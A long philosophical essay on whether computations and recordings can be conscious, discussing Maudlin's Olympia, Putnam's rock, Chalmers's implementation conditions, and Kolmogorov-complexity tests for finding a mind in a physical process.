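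### Giving up the supervenience thesis

A computationalist can also accept that the idle copies matter. In a July 1999 mailing-list discussion of how physical systems implement computations, Christopher Maloney argued that computation depends on the whole physical structure, including parts that stay inactive during a particular run, because those parts change the counterfactuals and so change the program. Bruno Marchal, who has his own argument about a filmed network of neurons, asked how an inactive block could be needed for an experience on a single run. Earlier in the discussion, a participant had written that the supervenience thesis was probably true of human brains but clearly false of Olympia.

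Maudlin agrees that the idle parts determine which program Olympia runs, since his argument depends on it. To conclude that they also determine whether Olympia has a toothache, we have to assume that experience depends on the program, which is the point in dispute. Treating brains as an exception doesn't work well either, because a brain can have a broken synapse that no signal was going to cross.

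One can consistently reject the thesis without believing in a soul, by holding that an experience depends on a system's whole physical state, idle parts included. Physically identical brains would still have identical experiences. But it is hard to understand how a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a toothache. Maudlin thinks that the computationalist would also lose a favourite argument. Defenders of machine minds often imagine replacing someone's neurons with silicon parts one at a time, and ask how it could matter what carries the impulses. The argument relies on our accepting that only the pattern of activity matters. Someone who thinks that an untouched piece of metal can matter cannot easily call it absurd that copper wires might. This would weaken one of the arguments for multiple realisability, though not Putnam's, which started from the variety of animals that feel pain.

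Standish considers whether the copies of Klara are idle. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is literally true, the troughs have other contents in other branches of the universe, and the copies are running there, so they are not inert if we count activity in every branch. But the extra pieces of metal would be jamming gears in some of those branches too, and it is no easier to see how events there could give the armature a toothache here than how a motionless copy could. Standish also holds that computationalism and the supervenience thesis remain incompatible if there is only one classical universe.

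Someone might instead apply the computational theory only to intelligence and understanding, which are more like capacities, and not to experience. We judge whether a student understands long division partly by what she would do with other numbers. Maudlin replies that people also exercise intelligence on particular occasions. He imagines an Olympia whose armature writes out the solution to a problem. On the computational theory, it solves the problem intelligently when the extra pieces of metal are out of the way, and stupidly when somebody moves them a few centimetres into place, even though its motions are exactly the same. This is easier to accept than the vanishing toothache, because "intelligently" may partly describe what else the machine could have done. But a student who has memorised one answer uses a different process from a student who works it out, while Olympia uses the same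 process in both cases.

### Accepting that the armature is conscious

One could also keep the supervenience thesis and conclude that the armature has the toothache with or without the copies. Standish describes Olympia as replaying a recording of Klara's run, and thinks Maudlin relies on an unstated assumption that such a machine is too simple to be conscious. Maudlin is more open about this than Standish suggests, because the necessity condition explicitly excludes trivial computations. Still, a computationalist could give up the necessity condition.

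Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, comes close to this conclusion. She asks us to imagine a machine that multiplies whole numbers but happens to receive a zero every time. It always gives zero, and the parts it would need for other products never move. Removing those parts would leave its activity unchanged, but it would no longer be running a multiplication program. She argues that, by Maudlin's reasoning, a computational theory of multiplication would be impossible, which nobody believes.

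She thinks Maudlin confuses a particular calculation with the program it belongs to. Whether a machine is multiplying seven by zero depends only on what it does at the time, but whether it is running the multiplication program also depends on what it would do with other numbers. Similarly, she says, having a particular experience depends on current activity, while being a conscious system also depends on the possibility of other experiences. The simple armature can therefore have a toothache without being a conscious system. She also accepts that if the wind briefly blew the leaves in her garden into an arrangement that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would have the corresponding experience for that moment.

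Multiplication differs from pain in a way that weakens the parallel. Whether a machine is multiplying may well depend on what it would do with other numbers, because nothing about multiplication has to be complete at the moment it happens. Maudlin's reason for the supervenience thesis was that a pain is complete at that moment. Hardcastle accommodates this by tying the experience to the actual calculation, but then she needs to explain what makes it that calculation. In her view, having a particular experience just is exhibiting the appropriate pair of input and output, and she admits that many different algorithms fit the same pair.

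This leaves too little to determine which experience the armature has. Standish gives a simple example of two programs that agree on one run. If two registers hold the same value, a program that combines them with "and" reaches the same state as one that combines them with "or". An engineer could fit a single armature with copies of any machine that would have read and written the same things in the same order. If one of these programs were sufficient for a toothache and another for a tickle, the sufficiency condition would imply that Olympia has a toothache with the first set of copies and a tickle with the second. Since the activity is the same with either set or with none, the supervenience thesis would then imply that the bare armature has both. A computationalist could insist that no two such programs produce different experiences, but it is hard to think of a reason for this that does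 not make the activity determine the experience and the program irrelevant.

Hardcastle also doubts that the armature ignores its input, because it fills a trough that has no barrier and empties one with a protruding plug. But in both cases the armature is responding to the rods and barriers, which the builder put in place before the run to suit a tape whose contents were already known. It does not respond to the water, which holds the data.

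### Causes in place of counterfactuals

Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein (2019) points out that Maudlin assumes suitable requirements about counterfactuals are enough to rule out such results. Olympia is a problem for computationalists who have already imposed those requirements.

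Maudlin's argument allows that a brain made of silicon or water tanks could be conscious, provided that its parts affected one another in the same pattern as ours. He objects that computationalism abstracts further, requiring only that the right counterfactuals hold between events, not that one event cause another. By that standard, a slack chain transmits information about the trough to the waiting copy because it would have pulled out the block if the water level had been wrong, while a rusted chain beside it transmits none. Maudlin proposes that the activity itself must support the counterfactuals that make up the program, as happens in a brain when one neuron sets off another. Olympia, he says, gives the illusion of Klara in action much as a film gives the illusion of motion.

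Someone who accepts multiple realisability can use this proposal to deny that a recording is a mind, because no recorded state causes the next one during playback. This argument doesn't depend on what the recording is made of or whether anyone could be rebuilt from it. The proposal also reverses Yudkowsky's verdict on his pair of machines. Machine Q would probably not be conscious, and the machine with the overruling record would be conscious if the original run was.

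Yudkowsky's worry that causation itself depends on counterfactuals still applies. On the pinball table, the ball's actual progress seems to include the fact that it would have gone straight on if a pin had not been in its way, but not the fact that a different push would have sent it into some other pin. Maudlin needs to distinguish in this way between counterfactuals that are part of what is happening and counterfactuals that only describe the surroundings. This is easy for a ball and a few pins, but harder for a brain, where a neuron's silence can affect what its neighbours do.

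## Putnam's rock and Chalmers's conditions for running a program

In his early papers on multiple realisability, Putnam compared minds to computer programs. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that no theory of the mind could rest on this comparison, because every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain kind. These programs are finite automata without input. Such a machine has a limited number of states, and each state alone determines the next.

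Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:05. Putnam argues that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because the light and gravity that reach it from outside act like a clock. Let $s_1$ stand for all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ for those of the second minute, and so on. Now choose an automaton, for example one that goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to B. If it starts in A, it goes through A, B, C, B and C, like the pointer machine on its short run. We can then label the rock's states to match:

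$$A = s_1, \qquad B = s_2 \text{ or } s_4, \qquad C = s_3 \text{ or } s_5.$$

Under this mapping the rock goes through A, B, C, B and C in five minutes. Putnam's own example alternates between two states for seven minutes, but the method works for any automaton without input and for any object whose states don't repeat. If going through the states of the right automaton of this kind were enough for a mind, the rock would have that mind, along with every other mind that could arise this way. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, mentions a version from the 1970s, attributed to Ian Hinckfuss, about a bucket of water in the sun.

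The rock matches a trace, and a recording is a stored trace. The recording has the better claim to running the program, because a simple rule such as "a white pixel means that the neuron is firing" is enough to read Mikula's GIF, whereas reading the rock takes a list of labels that somebody drew up by consulting the trace. Still, a good reason for denying that the rock runs the program might also exclude the recording, and that reason would have nothing to do with rebuilding anyone.

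### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that the rock's states never repeat. He also doesn't object to odd states like "$s_2$ or $s_4$", because whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he doubts that anyone can draw a suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states.

Chalmers objects that the rock's states aren't linked in the right way. If a system really runs the automaton, whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there, it must go on to a state labelled B. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional. The rock doesn't satisfy it even for the transitions that happened. If a lorry had driven past at 12:01, the rock might have ended up in a state that has no label. Putnam had argued that an omniscient mathematician could work out the rock's state in one minute from its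 state in the minute before. But the mathematician would also need to know everything that would act on the rock in the meantime, which Chalmers regards as cheating.

The automaton may also have rules that play no part in the run. Suppose one rule takes it from D to E, but it never enters D during the run. No state of the rock is labelled D, so nothing about the rock corresponds to this rule. Putnam has matched one run of the automaton and left out the rest of its structure, an observation Chalmers credits to Joseph O'Rourke.

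Yudkowsky worried that counterfactuals are subjective, and Putnam had a similar complaint. Philosophers often explain a counterfactual by asking what happens in the imagined situations most similar to the real one, and similarity is vague. Chalmers replies that his conditionals cover all the situations in which the system is in the given state, or perhaps most of them, so they don't depend on similarity. Laws of nature are general in much the same way. A law of gravity couldn't hold only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

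Accounts of implementation that differ from Chalmers's in other ways share this requirement. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, thinks it hopeless to define implementation in more basic terms, and says only that a system runs a program when the program describes it accurately. His example is a two-floor lift with buttons for up, down, open and close. The description is accurate only if pressing "up" on the first floor with the door closed would take the lift to the second floor, whether or not anybody presses it today.

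### A clock and a dial

After making these objections, Chalmers shows that Putnam could easily get around them. The rock needs a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on the surface would do for the dial.

Suppose the automaton goes from A to B and back, and from C to D and back. We label each combination of clock and dial as follows.

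| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

On the actual run the dial is at 1, so the system alternates between A and B. If somebody had set the dial to 2, it would have alternated between C and D. Every strong conditional is now true, including those about states that never occur. The last tick would need a successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never stops. The same method works for every automaton without input.

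It also works for a disk player. The player's position on the disk advances like a clock, and the volume knob stays where someone leaves it. With a long enough disk and a fine enough knob, the player therefore runs every automaton that takes no input. The simulated grid with the woman in her kitchen is one of these if we treat each whole frame as a single state with no parts, since nothing enters or leaves the grid. So Kanai and Ma's requirement that every state lead to the right next state excludes playback only if we also restrict how physical states may map to the states of the program.

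Chalmers concludes that automata without input are unsuitable for describing a mind. Each state leads to only one next state, and the sequence eventually loops, so any system with a clock and a dial can copy it. A person, by contrast, would have gone through different states if the world had treated her differently. He remarks that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

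Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. An automaton with inputs has to make the right transition for every combination of state and input, and Putnam's labels guarantee this only for the combinations that actually occur. But Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and a record of every input it has received runs every automaton that has the same outward behaviour as the system. Of the two boxes that light a lamp when the number of coins is odd, one flips a switch and the other counts. If the box with the switch also scratches a line on its wall for each coin, we can map three scratches to the counter's "three". The mapping will be right for any number of coins, although the box never uses the scratches.

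Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. If it also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it runs a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. He finds this very counterintuitive. It also threatens to turn computationalism into the view that only behaviour matters, as Putnam had claimed. Any two people who would behave alike in every situation would share a mind, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. The mapping that let Block's lookup table pass for Bertha's mind works in the same way.

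### States with parts

According to Chalmers, the trouble is that the states of these automata have no internal structure, whereas a brain has billions of parts that act on one another. He therefore proposes to describe minds with what he calls combinatorial-state automata. A state of such an automaton is a list,

$$[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n],$$

and each entry in the list has a limited number of possible values. For each entry there is a rule that gives its next value from the present values of all the entries and the input, though often only a few of them matter. The Game of Life is a simple case, with one entry for each cell. A Turing machine needs one entry for each square of its tape and one for the state of the machine itself.

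A physical system implements an automaton of this kind if we can divide the system into separate regions, one for each entry, and map the physical states of each region to the values of its entry so that the system changes state according to the automaton's rules. Leaving aside inputs and outputs, suppose the rules lead from $[S^1, \dots, S^n]$ to $[T^1, \dots, T^n]$. Then any physical state $[s^1, \dots, s^n]$ that maps to the first list must reliably cause the system to enter a state that maps to the second. This must hold for every possible list, including combinations of values that never arise.

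A two-part device shows why accidents rarely meet this condition. Its parts, X and Y, are each either 0 or 1. At every step, X takes Y's old value, and Y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old values was 1, and 0 otherwise.

| X and Y now | X and Y next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If we treated the four combinations as four states without parts, a clock and a dial could copy this table. But now we have to find X in one region of the rock and Y in another. We can use the left half for X and the right half for Y, assuming that each half contains a reliable clock. If the device starts with X at 0 and Y at 1, X takes the values 0, 1, 1, 0 and Y takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1. We can label the left half's first four states with X's values, in order, and the right half's first four states with Y's. Both halves then match the device at every step of the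 actual run.

But suppose the left half had been in its first state while the right half was in its third. Both labels would be 0, so both should still be 0 at the next step. Instead, each half moves on to its own next state, and both of those states are labelled 1. Of the nine ways to pair one of the left half's first three states with one of the right half's, only the three that occurred on the run lead to the right result. New labels can't fix this, because X is supposed to copy Y, and what the left half does next doesn't depend on the right half.

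The odds get worse very quickly as the number of parts grows. Even for two parts there are $4^4 = 256$ ways of giving each of the four combinations a successor, and only one is correct. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, considers an automaton with a thousand parts and ten values for each. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states has the right causal relations at less than one in

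$$(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}.$$

Trying many different labels would not make a match likely. Once we have settled on a thousand regions and ten physical states for each, there are only about $10^{9127}$ ways of matching the regions to the entries and the states to their values, which is a negligible number against odds like these.

Without the requirement of separate regions, we could define X and Y as two ways of sorting the states of the whole rock, and a clock and a dial would be enough again. Chalmers admits that the requirement may be too strict. An ordinary computer often moves a stored value around in its memory, so the value has no fixed region. He suggests either loosening the condition or treating such a computer as running a more complicated automaton, from which we can mathematically derive the intended one.

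The condition may also be too loose. Chalmers describes a system in which every part stores the complete earlier contents of all the parts. No two histories look alike, so the system's states can be labelled to match any combinatorial-state automaton. But with three parts, the contents triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. A system that copied a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's time. Chalmers still thinks a good definition should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

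### What playback gets wrong

Playback easily satisfies part of this condition. A computer playing back a recording of the two-part device holds X in one place in its memory and Y in another, and both have the right values at every step without anyone having to invent labels for them.

But suppose that a stray particle changes X from 0 to 1 at the first step. The memory now holds 1 and 1, so the next state should be 1 and 0. The player still loads 1 and 1, because at each step it loads the frame recorded for that step, whatever the memory contains. That frame is the correct next state for only one of the four combinations the memory could hold.

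Playback therefore fails because of its causal structure, however much the disk stores. If the disk had enough frames to show all four lines of the table, a builder could reconstruct the device exactly, but the player would still load frames as before.

Chalmers's condition gives the same verdicts on Yudkowsky's machines as Kanai and Ma's does. Its implications are less clear for Corbin's table, which lists the next whole board for every possible board in the Game of Life. If a machine using the table stores the board in memory cell by cell, changing one cell makes it look up a different entry and produce the right next board, so it seems to pass. But Chalmers's suggestion about a uniform mechanism might exclude the machine, since it needs a separate entry for every board.

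Maudlin would ask why any of this should matter to an experience if nobody interferes with the run. Chalmers answers in a footnote that what idle parts would have done in other circumstances helps determine which computation a system performs, though he adds that Maudlin's argument needs a detailed treatment. His answer explains why jamming Olympia's copies changes the program, but not why it should end an experience such as a toothache.

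### Deleting the unused transitions

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, presses this difficulty against Chalmers using a machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second, unless somebody applies a brake. The wheel's table has branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if we know in advance that the brake will be off for six seconds, the table reduces to a single sequence of positions, which Putnam's mapping can match to the states of a counter such as a car's milometer. Bishop thinks the same is true of any program whose input we know beforehand.

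He then compares two robots. The first runs a program of the kind that Chalmers considers sufficient for experience, with a red square in front of its camera the whole time. The second gets the same series of states from an open physical system, such as a rock, by Putnam's mapping. Bishop goes through the first robot's program one branch at a time and deletes the transitions that the robot never makes. The robot keeps reporting a red square. If it began with a vivid experience of red and ends with none, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere in the series. Yet each robot in the series differs from the one before it only in lacking transitions that neither ever makes. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that both of the original robots have the same experience, so if running a program ever produces experience, every rock has it too.

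Bishop is adapting the argument about replacing neurons with silicon parts, which Chalmers himself uses. According to Bishop, Chalmers replies that the first robot is sensitive to its input, while the second is like a clockwork toy. The silicon chips preserve the brain's organisation at every stage, but each of Bishop's deletions changes the robot's organisation a little. Someone who thinks that experience depends on organisation has no reason to expect it to survive all the deletions.

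Bishop replies by supposing that the link between the camera and the robot's image memory fails, so that the memory always contains a red square. The first robot will now report a red square whatever is in front of it. But it runs the same program on the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same too. Bishop infers that a lack of sensitivity to input can't by itself affect experience.

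Chalmers could answer with his earlier discussion of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. They still have minds, and he says they still run automata with inputs, provided we count signals to the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the inputs. The robot with the broken camera is similar. Its program would respond if the numbers in its image memory changed, but after Bishop's deletions it would not. So the broken camera shows that an experience doesn't need sensitivity to the outside world, but sensitivity to changes inside the robot may still matter.

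Oddly, deleting unused code might still dim the robot's experience of red. Chalmers could compare the deletions to gradual brain damage, but Klein's point about anaesthesia applies there too, because brain damage normally disrupts something the brain would have done.

Bishop's argument has another gap in the step from the stripped robot to the rock. Once he has deleted every unused transition, the robot resembles the pointer machine after the engineer removed three of its entries. Each state still causes the next, and the parts of the program still act on one another. The rock's states follow one another for reasons that have nothing to do with red squares, and only the labels connect them with the program. Bishop treats the stripped robot and the rock alike because both go through a single sequence of states. Someone who cares about causes, as Maudlin suggests we should, can agree that every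 deletion is harmless and still deny that the rock sees red.

Deleting unused transitions never turns a computed frame into one that a player fetches from a disk. So even if Bishop is right that unused transitions make no difference to experience, a computationalist can still exclude playback. Bishop's reasoning is a bigger problem for the reconstruction argument, because it implies that the original robot and the stripped one have the same experience, even though nobody could rebuild the original from the stripped one.

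### Two programs in one machine

Shagrir agrees that rocks don't run complicated combinatorial-state automata, but he objects that Chalmers's conditions allow one machine to run several complicated programs at once. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| both above 5 | above 5 | two 1s give 1 | two 1s give 1 |
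| both below 2.5 | below 2.5 | two 0s give 0 | two 0s give 0 |
| anything else | between 2.5 and 5 | at least one 0 gives 0 | at least one 1 gives 1 |

With the threshold at 5 volts, the gate computes "and", since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, it computes "or". Neither reading needs a strange list of labels, and under both the gate would respond correctly to inputs it never receives.

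We have to use the same threshold throughout a circuit, so a row of these gates is either all "and" or all "or". But Shagrir describes another gate that computes "and" at both thresholds. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are, below 2.5 volts if either input is, and in between otherwise. If the two kinds of gate alternate in a row of four, the row computes "and" four times at one threshold, and "and", "or", "and", "or" at the other. Shagrir argues that with enough suitable gates, an engineer could build a machine in which the same voltages run both a program sufficient for a mind and an equally complex program that might be sufficient for a different mind. One machine could also run the same program twice in different states, so that one mind saw a red ball and the other a blue one.

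Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter might support two minds, as when a powerful computer runs two AI programs at once. Shagrir finds his own cases more troubling because the extra minds would be deluded and would not affect anything. He takes these cases as a reason to reject the claim that the right computational structure is enough for a mind, which Chalmers (2012) defends in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*.

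Shagrir considers several ways of excluding the second program. Matthias Scheutz proposed taking the relevant physical states from an established theory, such as the theory of circuits, and starting from the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure. For Shagrir's gate, that automaton has three values (low, middle and high), and anything that runs it computes both "and" and "or". Counting only the three-valued automaton would exclude the second program, but a person would then have no mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two. Another option is to require particular physical outputs, such as arm movements. Shagrir objects that a robot with metal arms could then never run the same program as a human, and that the theory would move back towards behaviourism.

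If two people could share a machine in this way, a recording might be enough to rebuild only one of them. Suppose somebody records only whether each voltage in Shagrir's machine is above or below 5 volts. The record contains every state of the program that uses the higher threshold. But it doesn't distinguish 1 volt from 4 volts, so it leaves out much of what the other program did. So whether a recording is complete can depend on which of a machine's programs we are asking about.

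### Further conditions on the parts

Implementation may require more than separate regions. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, collects strange systems that have the right dispositions but seem very unlikely to be conscious. In one, shelves hold a frozen human brain for every state that a brain can be in, and an arrow points at one of the brains. A computer reads the input, searches the shelves for the brain whose state should come next, and moves the arrow to it. The selected states follow one another exactly as a living brain's would, and the system would also have responded correctly to any other input.

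This is close to a recording with a perfect player. The machine stores every possible frame and always selects the right one. Shiller suggests that a condition he calls independence would exclude it. Under this condition, the state of one part must not determine which piece of matter counts as another part. On the wall, the lump of tissue that counts as a particular neuron changes whenever the arrow moves.

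Another of Shiller's systems stores the whole state of a brain as one enormous number and looks up the next number in a table. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions already excludes this one, because every neuron's state has to be read from the same number. Shiller also considers a condition of naturalness, under which the physical states that we group together must have something physical in common. Chalmers rejected conditions of this kind because naturalness comes in degrees. Shiller replies that physicalists may have to accept that consciousness has no sharp boundary either. (One could also measure how long a description the mapping needs.)

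Shiller concludes that a system's parts and states must have integrity, meaning some unity apart from the roles we assign to them. He also suggests conditions that ordinary computers may not meet. Causal integration, for example, requires the parts to bring about their own changes. Neurons stimulate one another directly, whereas the numbers in a computer's memory do nothing until the processor fetches and alters them. Continuity requires each part to consist of the same material over time, but computers often move their data around. Shiller is ambivalent about many of these conditions and thinks that integrity alone supports each only weakly.

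Causal integration would exclude playback, but it would also exclude the original simulation. The numbers that represent the woman in her kitchen are as passive when the computer calculates the next frame as when it loads the frame from a disk. Continuity doesn't separate the two cases either, since both can use the same memory. Someone who thinks the simulation was conscious and the playback is not has to base that difference on how one frame leads to the next.

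## A clock read through a codebook and a mind under encryption

Chalmers lets anyone label a rock's states however they like, but rules the rock out because it would not have followed the computation in other circumstances. One could restrict the labels instead. A reader can find a mind in the rock only by using a list of labels that somebody made from the mind's history, so one might say that the mind was already in the list. This suggests improving the reconstruction argument by requiring that a process carries out a person's mental computation only if someone could read the person out of it without supplying the content themselves.

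### Moravec's clock

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted no such restriction. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) begins with a simulated person in a simulated world. A computer could run the simulation slowly or intermittently, and store its numbers in binary or Roman numerals, without the person noticing. Outsiders who want to watch need another program to turn the numbers into pictures. This translation may be very hard, but Moravec sees no obvious point at which it becomes too indirect to count, since a translation that is impractical today might be easy with a faster computer or new mathematics. He therefore proposes accepting every mathematically possible translation.

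One such translation is a table with a picture for each state of the process. With the right table, anything can simulate any world. Even a clock can, if a book describes what is happening in the world at each tick. Moravec remarks that the clock is unnecessary, because an observer could read the book at any speed. He also holds that simulated people experience their lives whether or not anyone outside can watch. He concludes that all possible worlds are equally real to the people in them, and that simulations, films and novels merely show them to us.

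Schweizer also treats a simple mapping between physical and computational states as the natural standard for implementation, because it is minimal and elegant. Moravec's version has a serious moral consequence. If a simulated person's agony already exists in some possible world, someone who runs the simulation doesn't add to it. Moravec accepts this and thinks such a programmer is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes about unhappy characters, though the simulation might still corrupt its viewers or let tortured minds escape into our world.

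The clock and the book together are a recording with an unusual player, since the book holds the frames and the clock only supplies page numbers. But Moravec himself gives a good reason to deny that the clock alone contains anything. He imagines a library of all possible books, in which a reader reaches a book by choosing its first symbol, then its second, and so on to the end. With 32 symbols, counting letters and punctuation marks, each choice takes five bits. Finding a book of 500,000 symbols therefore takes 2.5 million bits, the same number as writing it. The library contributes no information, and Moravec says the same about the set of all possible readings of a process. He still thinks that the characters in the books can appreciate their own existence.

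### The length of the mapping

Kolmogorov complexity gives us a way to measure how much the reader contributes. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines it as the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal Turing machine $U$ (a machine that can run any program) produce a given string of bits:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. The conditional complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input.

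Let $s$ be a description of a physical process and $m$ a description of the mind that somebody finds in it. $K(m \mid s)$ is the length of the shortest mapping from the process to the mind, and $K(m)$ is the length of the shortest description of the mind alone. If $K(m \mid s)$ is much less than $K(m)$, the process contains most of the mind. If the two are about equal, the reader supplied the mind. They are about equal for the clock, because its ticks would be the same whatever world the codebook described. For a living brain, $K(m \mid s)$ is far smaller than $K(m)$, because a general rule such as "a cell whose voltage spikes is firing" covers 100 billion neurons and takes almost no space compared with the 20 petabits that Sandberg estimated for one person's wiring.

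The shortest codebook would usually describe how to generate the frames instead of listing them. For the woman in her kitchen on the simulated grid, it would contain the first frame, the rule, and an instruction to apply the rule once for every tick. The reader would therefore have to supply and run a complete copy of the simulation.

Hal Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, proposed using Kolmogorov complexity in this way. He began with three statements that all seem true but cannot all be:

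- Whether a system is running a given program is a matter of interpretation.
- Running the right program can create any conscious being.
- Whether a given conscious being exists is an objective matter.

Yudkowsky denied the second, and Moravec in effect denied the third. Finney leaned towards denying the first. He could find Einstein's mind in his own couch only through an elaborate mapping of events there, whereas a much simpler mapping would find it in Einstein's brain. This is an objective reason to say that the brain runs Einstein's mind and the couch does not.

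Jacques Mallah made a similar proposal on another mailing list that summer. Chalmers had required each part of a computation to have its own region of space, which Finney thought would exclude people, since they move around. Mallah suggested using a program that finds each part wherever it is, and counting only the simplest such program. He called this the simplest mapping algorithm.

### The choice of language

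Finney raised two difficulties for Mallah's idea. One is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can write down a mapping of a certain length, but we can never rule out a shorter one. Finney didn't think this was fatal, because there might be a fact about which mapping is simplest, and so about which systems are conscious, even if nobody could ever know it.

He was more worried that the measure depends on the machine $U$. For any two machines, a fixed program lets one imitate the other, so their measurements never differ by more than the length of that program. If the program is a million bits long, this hardly matters for a mind of 20 petabits. But the program can be any length. Another participant pointed out that a machine could have a system built into its basic software and reproduce it on a one-word command. If that system were Einstein's mind, the mapping from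 the couch to Einstein would be very short.

Mallah answered that some universal machines are simpler than others, and that one could choose the machine with the fewest states and symbols. One might also average over all machines, though there are infinitely many and the result could depend on the order in which we list them. The other participant suggested adding the size of the machine to the size of the program, so that hiding Einstein in the machine would increase the total. The size of a machine also depends on how we describe it, so none of these proposals removes the arbitrariness completely. In practice this matters little, because in any language designed without Einstein in mind, the program needed to find him in his brain will be far shorter than the one needed to find him in a couch.

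Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* later took a different approach. It describes a weighing scale with a row of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, so the pointer's position reveals which weights are on the scale. If we read each pattern of weights as a binary number and label the pointer's positions "prime" or "not prime", the scale will seem to test numbers for primality, although the labels supply the answers. We can even reverse the meaning of some of the weights, so that the empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime. Mallah excludes such cases by requiring that the physical state behind one part of a computation not reveal the values of the other parts, or the earlier values that determined it, unless the part's own value in the computation already reveals them. The pointer fails this test because its position reveals every weight, while its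 value in the computation should be only "prime" or "not prime". The same rules exclude Chalmers's clock and dial without referring to length.

Requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough if the labels can be chosen freely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a newer triviality result by Sutter and colleagues, which is stronger than Putnam's. It shows that, with suitable translations, the physical system matches the abstract model on every counterfactual.

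### Where a mapping becomes too long

John Searle claimed that the molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. In the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009), a commenter called SilasBarta pointed out that the mapping from the wall to the program has to keep growing as the program runs, while a computer's screen and keyboard use the same mapping throughout. On this view, whoever keeps extending the mapping is running the program, and the wall contributes only noise. If a mapping can be too long, there should be some length at which it becomes so, but Paul Almond, who had written a series of essays on minds and interpretation, replied that no such length exists.

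Almond answered that we might care about only ten seconds of the program, for which a long but fixed mapping would be enough. SilasBarta then suggested comparing the length of the mapping with the length of the program it finds. Almond imagined a mind whose program is $10^{21}$ bits long. He thought it would be strange if the mind were conscious when a mapping of $10^{21}$ bits could find it, but ceased to exist when the mapping needed one more bit. SilasBarta compared the longer mapping to a computer whose owner has to check every answer by hand. Almond agreed that he would want his money back for such a computer, but said he would want it back just as much if the mapping were one bit shorter than the program.

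Almond extended the argument by imagining a mind that gradually encrypts itself, so that each step makes it slightly harder to find. There seems to be no step at which it would stop having experiences. He concluded that every reading finds a real mind, but that minds which are harder to find have less "measure", roughly meaning that they count for less when you estimate which mind you are. For example, suppose you might be either of two simulated people, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue one. If the second is much harder to find, you should expect to see red.

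A simple way to assign such a measure is to use the proportion of random programs that would find the mind. A fraction $2^{-n}$ of random programs start with a particular $n$-bit finder, so every extra bit in the finder halves the measure. A mind in a clock would then have a measure of something like $2^{-20{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A commenter called loqi asked who was meant to do the finding, and remarked that being hard to find seems to make no difference to the mind itself. Almond agreed that the mind would feel no different.

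Almond is right that nothing special happens at any particular bit. The comparison can still be useful, just as "bald" is a useful description even though there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. Finney had already accepted that his proposal would give only a degree of fit between a system and a program, and he regarded this fuzziness as objective.

### What the length test finds in a recording

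A recording easily passes the test if we are looking for a trace. Mikula's GIF needs no codebook, and its trace is at least as easy to read as the brain's. On Almond's view, a mind consisting of such a trace would have about the same measure in the playback as in the original run.

The result changes if the reader must recover the whole transition table. The pointer machine's four-step run fits 27 tables, so a reader who names one of them has chosen among them without help from the recording, however clever the mapping. A complete recording of the grid also passes this stricter test, because the reader needs only one frame and the rule. So the length test excludes the clock and the rock, but it excludes playback only when the recording is incomplete, a limitation it shares with the reconstruction argument.

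*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity differently. It measures how many independent outputs a system produces in response to different inputs. Putnam's labels don't help a wall score well, because the wall gives no such outputs. A playback would presumably score badly too, since it produces the same frames whatever anyone says to it. But this is a measure of intelligence, not of whether something is a mind. The grid with the woman in her kitchen would probably score badly as well, because it receives no inputs and each frame determines the next.

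### A translation that does all the work

The length test doesn't account for how much computation the reader must do to apply a mapping. For example, the mapping "apply the rule once for every tick" is very short, but the reader has to do an enormous amount of computation to get from a scan of the woman's first frame and a running stopwatch to the woman at any later moment.

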